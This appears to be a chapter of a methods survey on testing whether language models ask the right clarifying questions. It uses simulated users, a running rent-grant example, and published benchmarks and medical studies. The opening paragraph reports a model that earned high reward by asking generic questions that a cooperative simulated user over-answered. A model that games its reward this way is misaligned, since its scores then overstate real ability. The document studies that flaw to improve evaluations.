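If the simulated user fully answers a generic question, such as whether it wants to add anything, the model no longer has to work out what it needs. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained with a cooperative simulated user, which responded to such questions by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The model earned high rewards for asking them, but the habit failed on harder tasks that needed precise questions, and the conversations fell into unnatural loops. The researchers switched to a stricter user for training but kept the standard one for testing, so generic questions could presumably still help the model in the test.

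VagueBench partly solves this problem. When the model asks "any requirements for your meal?", the user mentions the business occasion but not the budget or the private room, because only the occasion matches the question precisely. This stops the model from collecting the whole sheet, but it also makes the user misleading, since anyone who asked that question and heard only about a business meal would reasonably conclude there were no other requirements.

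Ask2Decide, by Tang and colleagues, closes this loophole by requiring each question to name a specific object. But a real dispatcher whose truck broke down this morning would mention it as soon as anyone asked whether something had changed today, and probably before that. Under the rule, the model has to think to ask about the trucks. That is much harder in the large tasks, which have many named flights, vessels or work orders. The user sends at most 15 messages and accepts at most three objects per question, so a model can ask about no more than 45 objects.

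Under the strict rule, a model therefore learns nothing from a sensible opening question. A tester who finds this too artificial could have the user reveal one fact in reply, chosen in advance and the same for every model. Tenant C might say, "Well, I only moved in five months ago," which is natural to mention but doesn't settle the case. The tester could also run the cases under both rules to see how much a model's score depends on the user's refusal to answer open questions.

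### Several questions in one message

VagueBench's user answers every question in a message. This seems fair, since asking two good questions together is no worse than asking them separately, and a user who answered only one would make the model look slow. But a model could send a long list of questions and get all the facts at once. In the runs where Zhang and colleagues encourage models to ask questions, they also tell the models to ask at most one at a time. Tang and colleagues limit the user instead, with their cap of three objects.

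A cap of three would hardly matter for the rent grant, because two messages could get all five facts. It is probably simpler to have the tenant answer everything and to count individual questions instead of messages. A questionnaire with twenty questions then counts as twenty, which better reflects the effort of filling it in.

### Questions the tenant can't answer

Eventually a model will ask something the sheet doesn't cover, such as whether the tenant has a flatmate. Published simulators handle this differently. VagueBench uses its deflections. The user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) answers only from its background information and otherwise says exactly "That is irrelevant". In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification*, the user must not invent missing details and says it doesn't remember.

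Each of these replies can distort the test. By answering "That is irrelevant", the simulated user reveals that the model can drop the subject, which a real tenant who doesn't know the rule couldn't do. "You decide for me" is a reasonable answer to a question about wine, but a strange one when the model asks whether the user has a flatmate, since most people know. A deflection can also be false. If the model asks whether the diner wants somewhere quiet, the simulated user may fail to connect this with the private room and reply that it has no particular preferences. The model then loses marks for accepting that answer.

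In factual cases, it is better for the tenant to give an ordinary answer, added after a pilot run, if there is one. Otherwise, the tenant can say "I'm not sure, sorry", and the tester can log the question and decide afterwards whether the missing answer affected the result.

A fact that the tenant really doesn't know should have its own entry, because not knowing is part of the case and the model can't tell it apart from a deflection if both use the same words. A tenant who can't remember when they moved in could say, "I'd have to look at my tenancy agreement." The tester then has to decide whether the tenant can look. If so, the sheet needs a second reply with the date, which the tenant gives when the model asks them to check. If not, the model can't give a low earner without a child a certain answer, and should explain that the grant depends on the date, which the tenant needs to find out.

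### Users who are wrong

A tenant may also say 1,350 when the payslip shows 1,530. If the grader goes by the payslip, the model needs a way to discover the mistake, or it will be marked wrong after asking all the right questions. The sheet can have a second income entry that the tenant reads out when the model asks for the payslip. This is fair because real advisers ask for documents, but it tests whether the model checks facts as well as whether it asks for them, so these cases are easier to interpret as a separate set.

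A user can also have all the facts right but misunderstand what those facts mean. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated such patients using 1,273 multiple-choice exam cases. GPT-4o-mini rated how plausible each wrong option would be as a patient's own explanation, and the highest-rated one became the patient's belief. GPT-4o-mini also played the patient, who kept to this belief throughout, emphasising whatever supported it and playing down the rest. The patient was not supposed to omit or invent anything. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model chose an option.

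Accuracy was 7 to 39 percentage points lower with the biased patient than with one who gave a neutral account. GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64.0% to 25.0%, the score expected from random guessing. For every model, more than a third of the errors with the biased patient repeated the patient's own wrong diagnosis. Telling the models to watch for bias, or to separate facts from opinions, helped little and inconsistently. Passing the finished conversation to o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most models. Zuo and colleagues credit the separation of conversation from diagnosis. But the original models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so the gain may have come from letting a model reason before it answered.

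All of these models are old, and newer ones may resist better. The patient also opened with a detailed account that included examination findings, so the study is mostly about whether a model can resist a suggestion, and much less about whether it can find missing facts. The method of construction is still useful. For the rent grant, tenant C could open with "I rent my flat. I suppose I can't get the rent grant because I've only just moved in?" The facts and the right decision stay the same, but the model now has a reason to say no before it has asked about the child. (Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, go further and have users state false claims that the model must correct.)

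### Leaks and inventions

The simplest design uses a single prompt. In VagueBench, GLM-5.1 receives the whole sheet and the rules, then identifies what the question matches and writes the reply in one step. Zhang and colleagues use a low temperature, which makes the output less random, and log every turn for inspection. The design is cheap to run and handles unusual phrasing, but every hidden fact is in the model's prompt whenever it writes a reply.

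*VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, warns that language models playing the user are hard to control and leak information, which makes the tasks too easy. It restricts what the simulated user can see and uses additional replies written in advance. In the coding tasks of *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated user has the full specification and may answer questions about it, but must never paste it or write code. The model playing the user produces a structured record, and the assistant sees only one field of it.

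*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) includes transcripts that show how simulated users leak withheld facts. The benchmark tests assistants that look things up with online tools. Each problem has a vague opening request and a few withheld keywords, and the simulated user sees the conversation but not the assistant's use of its tools. In one problem, the user asks when the "big game" is, and the withheld keywords are NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. One assistant asked which sport or game the user meant. The user replied that they were in Los Angeles, were a huge Lakers fan, and meant an NBA game in October, which revealed all four keywords in response to one question. The simulated user was told to work in relevant keywords naturally and not to give them all at the start, but it was also told that real users often provide more information than necessary. Another assistant guessed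 without asking anything, and the user revealed the October date range while correcting it.

Later in the same conversation, the simulated user invented a fact. When the assistant couldn't find the schedule, the user claimed to have looked it up and said the first home game was on October 28 against the Sacramento Kings. That game wasn't on the sheet or mentioned earlier in the conversation, but the rest of the dialogue relied on it. The instructions forbade the user to attribute information to the assistant or its tools that they had not provided, but allowed the user to add new details.

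Gholami and colleagues did have a checker. A second call to the same model looks for eleven kinds of fault in each user message, and if it finds any, a third call rewrites the message. A trial on 1,272 messages produced 536 rewrites. In those, the number of faults detectable by a fixed set of rules fell from 335 to 197, and a human judge comparing 120 pairs blind preferred the rewritten message 63% of the time. But the most common complaint was about reused sentence patterns. None of the eleven faults involves comparing the message with the hidden facts, and the checker did not catch the invented game.

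A checker for an elicitation test needs the question and the fact sheet. It should list the facts in the simulated user's reply, confirm that the question asked for them, and flag anything that isn't on the sheet. VagueBench includes a program that does part of this, and Zhang and colleagues use it to credit the model with the facts it has obtained. On 50 turns, the program's agreement with two human readers was 0.80 and 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The readers' agreement with each other was 0.84. Zhang and colleagues also instruct the program to list details that are in the text but not on the sheet, so a tester could use it to catch invented details in each reply before the reply reaches the model.

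### Letting code choose the facts

Another remedy is to split the work between ordinary code and a language model. For Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues built a simulated user called CalOp that works this way. Code first sets the limits for the turn, including the maximum number of facts and the length of the reply. A language model then selects the notes that the question literally asks about, and a second call to the model writes the reply. Code alone can't select the notes because free-text questions can take any form.

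A tester could give code more control in the rent-grant case. A first model would read the question and return only labels, such as "income" and "residence". Code would look up those entries and pass them to a second model to put into words. The second model couldn't leak the fact about the child, because it wouldn't have seen that entry. It could still garble a fact or make one up.

Tang and colleagues tested for such errors with a script that requests every note in turn and then works out a plan. If the script misses the best plan, the error probably came from the simulated user. They compared CalOp with a simulated user that ran on a single prompt. The single-prompt user gave no wrong answers, and the script found the best plan in all 22 tasks. With CalOp, 1.1% of the answers were wrong or invented, and the script found the best plan in 21 tasks. In the task that failed, the reply mentioned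 a football match but left out that the person couldn't attend.

So splitting the work did not make the answers more accurate. CalOp's advantage is that it lets Tang and colleagues control how much the user says and how, which they wanted so they could imitate real people. An error rate of 1.1% is small, but if errors are independent, about one in nineteen conversations with five answers will contain at least one error. Tang and colleagues have since added a check that replies agree with the notes, but their published test of CalOp doesn't cover it.

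For the rent grant, the script would ask tenants A to D about all five facts, one at a time, and apply the rule to their replies. The verdicts should be yes, no, yes and no. The tester should also read the replies, because a leak won't change the verdict of a script that asks for everything anyway. If the tenant mentions the child when the script asks about income, the release rule has failed even though the verdict is right. A few questions whose answers aren't on the sheet will show whether the tenant invents answers. A second script can ask only open questions and make small talk. A model could get any deciding fact this script collects without knowing what to ask.

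## Checking the simulated user against real people

The two scripts can confirm that the simulated tenant follows its instructions, but they can't show whether a model that does well with it would also do well with real tenants, who may misread a question, forget when they moved in or answer in two words.

Tang and colleagues had people play the user in Ask2Decide and compared two simulated users with them. They first checked whether the simulated replies had the same form as people's, then whether they were true to the notes, and finally whether the tested model ended up with plans similar to those it reached with people. It makes sense to keep that order because comparing form takes only a set of human replies, while the last check takes complete conversations, which aren't worth running with a simulated user that gets its facts wrong.

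### How people answered

Nineteen participants completed 79 sessions on 22 of the planning tasks and wrote 321 replies. In each session, the participant played the person who needs a plan, and the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked questions and submitted plans. The participants weren't dispatchers or nurse managers, so Tang and colleagues gave them what an expert would know: notes with the hidden facts, a check on whether each plan would work that day, and an optional assistant that pointed to the relevant note. Participants typed answers in their own words, and the researchers told them to answer only questions about a specific object.

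People's replies averaged 24.2 characters, excluding spaces and punctuation. Those of the default simulated user, a language model with a single prompt, averaged 35.1. The biggest difference was in replies to a wrong plan. In 43% of these replies, people rejected the plan or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would correct it. The default user withheld that fact in only 7%.

Suppose the model overlooks that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00. The default user will nearly always reply with that deadline, and the model can fix its plan without asking anything. A person may just write "that won't work", and the model then has to find out why.

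With the default simulated user, 48.5% of first plans and 6.1% of final plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 32.9% and 7.6% with real people. So the default user seems to have made the task harder than people did before the first plan, and easier afterwards. Missing facts caused most of the early failures. When the model received every fact at the start, 3.0% of first plans failed with the default user and 6.3% with people.

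### A simulated user calibrated on those replies

CalOp, the simulated user that combines code with a language model, bases its behaviour on these sessions. Tang and colleagues used the 161 replies of nine participants to measure how often people accepted, rejected or corrected a plan, gave a hint, or answered in a word or two. They also measured how many facts people gave and how much they wrote. At each turn, the code randomly chooses the simulated user's behaviour based on these measurements. The language model then writes the reply and is given real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

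| | People | Default user | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Withholds the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plan is the best possible | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Final plan can be carried out | 91.5% | 93.9% | 92.4% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

To compare the form of the replies, Tang and colleagues gave each simulated user the conversation that led up to each of the 321 human replies and had it write its own reply. They then compared the simulated and human averages on 11 measures. For each measure, they divided the gap between the two averages by the human average, or by 0.05 if the human average was smaller than that. The mean of the 11 results is the simulated user's distance from people, so lower is better.

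CalOp scores 0.213, an improvement on the default user's 0.395. Just over half of the improvement comes from reply length and withholding after a wrong plan, both of which CalOp's code sets directly. On the eight measures missing from the table, such as colloquial language, repetition and the number of sentences, CalOp still differs from people by an average of about 27%.

The true distance is probably larger than 0.213, because the 321 replies include the 161 that supplied CalOp's rates and because this version followed four others with larger distances. CalOp also doesn't reproduce differences between individuals. If some participants nearly always withheld the correcting fact and others hardly ever did, CalOp would withhold it about half the time in every conversation, which matches neither group.

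On truth to the notes, CalOp did slightly worse than the default user because of its few wrong or invented answers. *LexPilot*, a benchmark of legal consultations, adds a test that is easy to copy. *LexPilot* (2026) describes deleting a fact from the simulated client's sheet, along with anything that would give it away, and asking the same question again. The client should now admit to not knowing. Two experts read the replies in shuffled order and looked for wrong answers, facts revealed without permission and unsupported claims. (Experts also checked the simulated patient in CRAFT-MD.)

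The comparison of plans is the least conclusive of the three. Final plans were about equally good with people, the default user and CalOp, and with only 22 tasks the uncertainty is much larger than the differences. CalOp came closer to people on average loss, while the default user came closer on the share of best possible plans. The comparison also uses final plans, whereas Ask2Decide scores a model's questions by its first plan. In a later run on the 24 smaller tasks, 16 first plans failed with CalOp and 14 with the default user. That run used a different solver and some extra rules, so its results can't be compared directly with the 32.9% with people, but there is no sign in them that calibration brought first plans closer to the human result.

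### When people consult a model about symptoms

Participants in Ask2Decide had every fact in a short list, whereas members of the public who describe an illness have to work out for themselves what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised study in which 1,298 UK adults had to do this. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly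 a search engine or a trusted website.

When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and was better at naming relevant conditions.

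The score for naming conditions dropped at two stages. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, 18 to 32 percentage points lower than when the same models were given the full text. People then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people were not very good at picking the correct ones. An elicitation test doesn't measure this second drop, because the model gives the final answer in that test.

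To see what went wrong in the conversations, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine apparently never did. One participant whose scenario was gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

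Other failures were clearly model errors. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two more, it focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line to a participant in Britain.

Some failures are harder to attribute to either the user or the model. Two participants with the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model. But only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which seems to have been decisive. The first participant left that fact out,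 but the model could have asked for it with one question. The same is true of the gallstones case. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so counting every omission as a user error would ignore what an elicitation test measures, which is whether the model asks for the facts it needs.

The researchers collected these conversations between August and October 2024, and all three models were long out of date when the study appeared. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current models. The finding about first messages should hold up better, since people wrote those messages before the model had replied.

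#### The same scenarios with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, running each scenario ten times with each model. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both much more often than the human participants did. Their results also varied far less than the humans' did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

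The simulated scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. If a ten-point rise among simulated patients went with a ten-point rise among people, the regression coefficient would be 1. It was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for the conditions. These estimates are rough because there were ten scenarios per model, but they are far below 1.

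This comparison is somewhat unfair to simulated users in general, because the simulated patient had to answer the final questions itself. GPT-4o can draw on extensive medical knowledge even when prompted that it has none, so it could probably identify a good suggestion that a member of the public would overlook. The rent-grant test avoids this problem because the tenant only supplies facts.

### Customers who say too much

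τ-bench is a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played the customer in all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with some.

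The simulated customers made the work easier by giving more details at once. A person might write that they need help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulated customer would supply the full name, email address, order number and date. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. *TRACER* (2026) describes a similar pattern in customer-service dialogues. Judges who marked the Gemini and Doubao simulators as non-human cited information overload in 78.2% to 87.2% of cases.

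Fixing the opening message and having the simulated user disclose facts only when asked prevents this fault, but it can also produce a tenant who volunteers nothing, unlike most people. In Ask2Decide, participants given the same instructions as the default user revealed slightly more hidden facts per reply.

Telling the simulated user how people behave doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of behaviour, agent success and user ratings into a score out of 100 for similarity to real users. The best simulated customer scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When the researchers added their findings about real customers to GPT-5-mini's prompt, its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A more elaborate approach, described in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), has worked better. A program writes personas, runs them, compares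 the conversations with real ones on 19 features and revises itself. Annotators judged the resulting users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as standard simulated users.

#### Which people?

For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran 18 of the τ-bench shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. Its average was 50.6% with Americans who spoke Standard American English, but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A tester who recruited only Americans who spoke Standard American English would have concluded that the simulated customer was accurate.

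They also report that the agent succeeds less often with simulated customers than with real people on the hardest tasks, and more often on moderate ones. Some of this difference would appear anyway, because they had sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs. An agent that fails a task in all five runs will often do a little better when the task is run again, whoever plays the customer.

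Their analysis of failed conversations, 45 with people and 45 with simulated customers, matters more for an elicitation test. They traced 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. With simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. Overall success rates can be similar even when failures have different causes, so it's worth reading some human transcripts before deciding what to fix in the model.

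### Training a model to be the user

Companies train chatbots to be helpful, thorough and clear, which prepares them poorly to play a user who writes very little, such as a tenant who types eight words. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's messages and decide when to stop. They used about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and wrote a short summary of what each person wanted.

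UserLM-8b stays in the user's role better than a prompted chatbot does. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, refrained from answering in only 39% of cases, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b. A simulated tenant that behaved like GPT-4o might start working out its own eligibility instead of leaving that to the chatbot.

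Naous and colleagues also ran UserLM-8b on mathematics and coding tasks in the style of Laban and Hayashi's test. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 57.4% with UserLM-8b and 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user. They take the lower score as a more realistic estimate. Realism may explain part of the drop, since UserLM-8b varied its pace much more. But UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in the task, such as insisting that a function be named "rabbit". It did this 43.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. The score alone doesn't show whether an assistant did badly because its user was realistic or because its user was unreliable. On the shop and airline tasks, which are unlike its training data, UserLM-8b got only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

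UserLM-8b's successor, UserLM-2.0, is more reliable. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model during training for conveying the whole request and for fooling a detector of simulated users. They retrained the detector every 25 steps so that the model couldn't rely on one trick. They call a conversation valid if it covers at least 80% of the request, ends properly, has no basic faults such as copying the instructions, and passes as human with at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8b, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt, and 80.2% for real conversations. For requests with seven parts, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6%, so a tester who used it for a case with many hidden facts would have to discard most conversations.

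Gul and colleagues also measured how quickly people reveal what they want. Real users conveyed 56% of the request in their first message, while prompted chatbots playing the user conveyed 70% to 77%. The researchers derived each request from what the person eventually wrote, so it excludes any fact the person never mentioned. These figures therefore can't show how often people leave a fact out entirely, as nine of the 30 participants in the Oxford transcripts apparently did. Training a model on such conversations teaches it how people spread out what they say, but not the facts they were never asked for.

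### Users who open up only to some models

In all these designs, the simulated user answers a good question even if the model asks it rudely. Real people may not reveal debts, drinking or a failing marriage until they trust the listener. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user for testing companion chatbots, which offer emotional support. What this simulated user discloses depends on how the chatbot behaves.

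Each simulated person has a list of things they might talk about, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A hidden trust level $k$, from 0 to 4, determines which of these they can reveal. Surface facts are available from the start, feelings from $k=2$, and vulnerabilities only at $k=4$. When the training conversations were built, a language model sorted each chatbot reply into one of eight classes, and code updated $k$. Accurately reflecting a feeling raises $k$ to at least 2. To raise it further, the chatbot must keep this up and then handle a disclosed feeling well. Judging or lecturing lowers $k$ by one and makes the person guarded about the subject. A bland reply changes $k$ to $\min(k,1)$, so at level 3 it lowers trust to 1, while a lecture lowers it only to 2.

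Liu and colleagues trained models on these conversations and measured how much the simulated people's disclosure depended on the chatbot's tact. Their score is the share of simulated people who revealed feelings to a considerate chatbot but not to a tactless one, minus the share who did the reverse. In English, the score was 0.14 for an untrained model and 0.68 after training.

The evidence that real people work this way is mixed. In 999 real Chinese conversations, people tended to reveal deeper material after the chatbot had earned it, but the chatbot's behaviour didn't reliably predict how deep a person would eventually go. An apparent link between the two mostly disappeared when the judging model assessed each speaker in a separate call. A simulated user trained only on real conversations showed almost none of the gated behaviour. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to how rarely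 the chatbots in those conversations behaved well, but it means the simulated user learned the rule from conversations written to follow it. Human raters shown a real line and a simulated one mistook the simulated line for the real person's in 37.8% of judgements, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Changing the simulated user also changed the results for the 12 chatbots under test. Using a prompted GPT-5.1 raised every chatbot's score by about half a point but hardly changed the ranking. Using a simulated user trained without the explicit rules for each item caused no detectable change in scores, but some chatbots moved three places in the ranking, compared with one at most when the original user was rerun. Liu and colleagues therefore accept a replacement only if it preserves both ranking and scores. This is a sensible test of whether two simulated users are interchangeable,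 but it only compares them with each other, so passing it doesn't show that either resembles people.

For the rent grant, trust probably matters little when the chatbot asks how long someone has lived in a flat. It could matter for questions about income, or about a child the tenant hasn't mentioned to the landlord. A tester who wants to cover this should run a tenant who withholds such facts as a separate version. Otherwise a low score could mean either that the model didn't ask about income or that it asked tactlessly, and those problems need different fixes.

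### Dividing the work

Simulated users are cheap, but a team can also afford to test with real people before a release, though it could hardly afford to do so after every change to a prompt. Gul and colleagues put the cost of 100 valid conversations at \$205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the user and \$0.11 with UserLM-2.0. Most of the \$205.20 is for conversations that failed their test of naturalness, and a single conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol costs about 14 cents. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for up to two conversations. When accuracy is near 50%, a team needs about 400 conversations per model to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two models. At Bean and colleagues' rate, that would cost about £450 per model, before platform fees and staff time.

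Repeatability is the stronger argument for simulated users. The same simulated tenant can be tested with twenty models, or twenty times with one model, without learning from earlier conversations. A person who has played tenant A knows what the questions will be by the time they play tenant B. Simulated users are therefore well suited to comparisons in which only the model, the prompt or one hidden fact changes. If a model never asks about the child in 100 conversations where the tenant would have answered, no human study is needed to show that the model has a fault.

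Tests with simulated users can't show how often real tenants would get the right answer, because that depends on what tenants put in their first message, whether they understand "dependent child" and whether they give up after the third question. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing models broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each field, to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. Trying two or three different simulated users first takes little effort and will expose some results that depend on which one was used. In Seshadri and colleagues' runs, changing only the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

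In the Oxford, τ-bench and Ask2Decide studies, participants acted out situations they had read about, without real rent to pay or real pain. Someone who works from a list of five facts will probably mention more of them than a real tenant would. For the rent grant, it would therefore help to describe the tenant's life in a few paragraphs, with the five facts scattered among others, and to have participants write their own opening message. Bean and colleagues put irrelevant details in their scenarios for this reason.

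## Running the conversations and finding where accuracy is lost

Suppose a model gives the right verdict to 60 of 100 simulated tenants. It may never have asked the other 40 about their children, or it may have asked and then misapplied the rule. Some of the 60 correct verdicts may also have been lucky guesses. To find out, the tester runs each case several times and changes only which facts the model has when it decides.

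### Four runs of the same case

In the full-information condition, the model gets every fact at the start. For tenant C, it gets the opening message followed by all five sentences on the fact sheet. If the model still says no, it has misapplied the rule, and better questions wouldn't have helped. In the first-message condition, the model decides from only "I rent my flat. Can I get the rent grant?", which shows how accurate it is when it has to guess. The third condition is the conversation. Afterwards, the tester summarises the facts revealed in the conversation and gives the summary to the same model in a new chat.

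| Difference in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Full information minus conversation | The total loss |
| Conversation minus first message | What the model gained by asking |
| Full information minus summary | The loss from facts that never came out |
| Summary minus conversation | The loss from having to gather the facts from a dialogue |

The loss from missing facts and the loss from scattered facts add up to the total loss. If the model asks tenant C about income and residence but not about the child, it will probably answer no both in the conversation and when given the summary, and yes only when given full information. If it asks about the child but overlooks the answer, it should answer correctly when given the summary.

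### Where GPT-4 lost its accuracy

CRAFT-MD, the test of medical conversation, included all four runs. Johri, Jeong and colleagues published the results in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). They used 2,000 short case descriptions, 1,800 of them from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. A simulated patient was given the case description and told to reveal no more than each question asked for. The tested model asked one question at a time until it gave a diagnosis. The researchers then deleted that diagnosis and asked the model to choose from four options. For the summary, GPT-3.5 rewrote the patient's side of the conversation as a third-person paragraph.

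| Model | Full vignette | Conversation | Summary | First message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.820 | 0.627 | 0.669 | 0.520 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.657 | 0.467 | 0.507 | 0.435 |
| Mistral-7B, version 2 | 0.637 | 0.426 | 0.513 | 0.448 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.395 | 0.319 | 0.335 | 0.304 |
| GPT-4 without answer choices | 0.486 | 0.264 | 0.272 | 0.133 |

These models are now only of historical interest, but the arithmetic is still a good example. With answer choices, GPT-4's accuracy was 0.193 lower in the conversation than on the vignette. Summarising the same facts recovered 0.042 of this. The remaining 0.151, nearly four fifths of the loss, seems to have come from facts that GPT-4 never obtained.

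Mistral scored slightly lower after a conversation than from the patient's first message, but 0.065 higher from the summary than from the first message. Its questions had apparently brought out useful facts that it couldn't use in dialogue form. Without the summary run, a tester would have concluded that the questions were useless.

A new version of a model can also improve much more in one condition than in another. Between versions 1 and 2, Mistral's accuracy rose by 0.196 on full vignettes but only 0.095 in conversation. Without answer choices, it rose by 0.048 on vignettes and fell slightly in conversation.

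#### Why the split is rough

Some of GPT-4's 0.151 drop in accuracy has little to do with the questions it asked. Some vignettes include examination findings and laboratory results, which a patient is unlikely to know. The prompt told the model to ask about age, sex, symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, so it had little reason to ask for a blood count. In the full-information run, it was given those findings and results.

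The wording also changed, because the patient had instructions to use lay language. Every vignette the expert reviewers read contained medical terms, but only 7.22% of the conversations did. For example, a "vesicular rash" became "a sudden rash with blisters". If a precise term helped the model recognise a disease, its absence counts here as a missing fact.

The 0.042 is just as hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 summarized only the patient's lines, so when a patient answered "No, I've just been in the hospital", its input didn't show that the question had been about contact with new substances. This probably made the summaries worse. On the other hand, models sometimes refused to choose an option after an uninformative conversation, and Johri and colleagues marked those refusals wrong. The prompt for summaries was worded differently, and part of the gain may be due to that wording.

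The loss splits differently in the free-response scores, shown in the bottom row of the table. GPT-4's score fell by 0.222 between vignette and conversation, and the summary recovered only 0.008, which could easily be chance. Perhaps a tidy paragraph helps a model recognise the right option but not think of it unaided. Free-response scores are also lower partly because some vignettes fitted several diagnoses once the options were removed, and because the grader rejected any diagnosis more specific than the official answer. By asking questions, GPT-4 closed a similar share of the gap between first message and full vignette in both formats, 36% with answer choices and 37% without.

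A tester with a fact sheet can avoid most of these problems. The test code already tracks which facts the tenant has revealed, so it can write the summary by copying those sentences from the sheet, without a second language model. The summary then never contains a "No" without the question it answers. The full-information message uses the same kind of sentences, in the same order and with the same instructions, and differs from the summary only by including every fact.

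### When the facts arrive anyway

Under scheduled disclosure, the model receives every fact no matter what it asks, so any drop in accuracy compared with getting all the facts at once comes from how it handles them. Laban and Hayashi measured this drop for 15 models on 600 tasks in programming, databases, tool use, arithmetic, captioning and summarising. On average, models scored 39% lower, in relative terms, when the pieces of a task arrived over several turns than when they had the whole task at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so cutting the tasks into pieces caused little of the loss.

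The loss can occur even in a short conversation. In a smaller experiment on 31 tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when a task came in two pieces. The loss also depends on the task. Neither model got worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because later sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones. In the rent grant, by contrast, one late fact can reverse the verdict.

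#### Answering too early

Laban and Hayashi attribute the lost accuracy mainly to models answering too early. A model gives a complete answer before it has the facts, fills the gaps with assumptions, and then builds on that answer instead of starting again. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Early answers may not have caused all of this difference, since some tasks may both invite a quick answer and be hard to get right. However, even correct programs were 27% longer when the task was revealed in pieces, a sign of leftover assumptions.

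In a more direct comparison on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got the bulleted list at the start, 59.1 when the pieces arrived one by one, and 76.6 when the user followed those pieces with a closing message that repeated them all. The model had the whole list in both the first and last cases, so the 14-point gap presumably comes from the conversation above the list, including the model's own wrong answers. This is a good reason to give a model its summary in a new chat rather than at the end of the old one.

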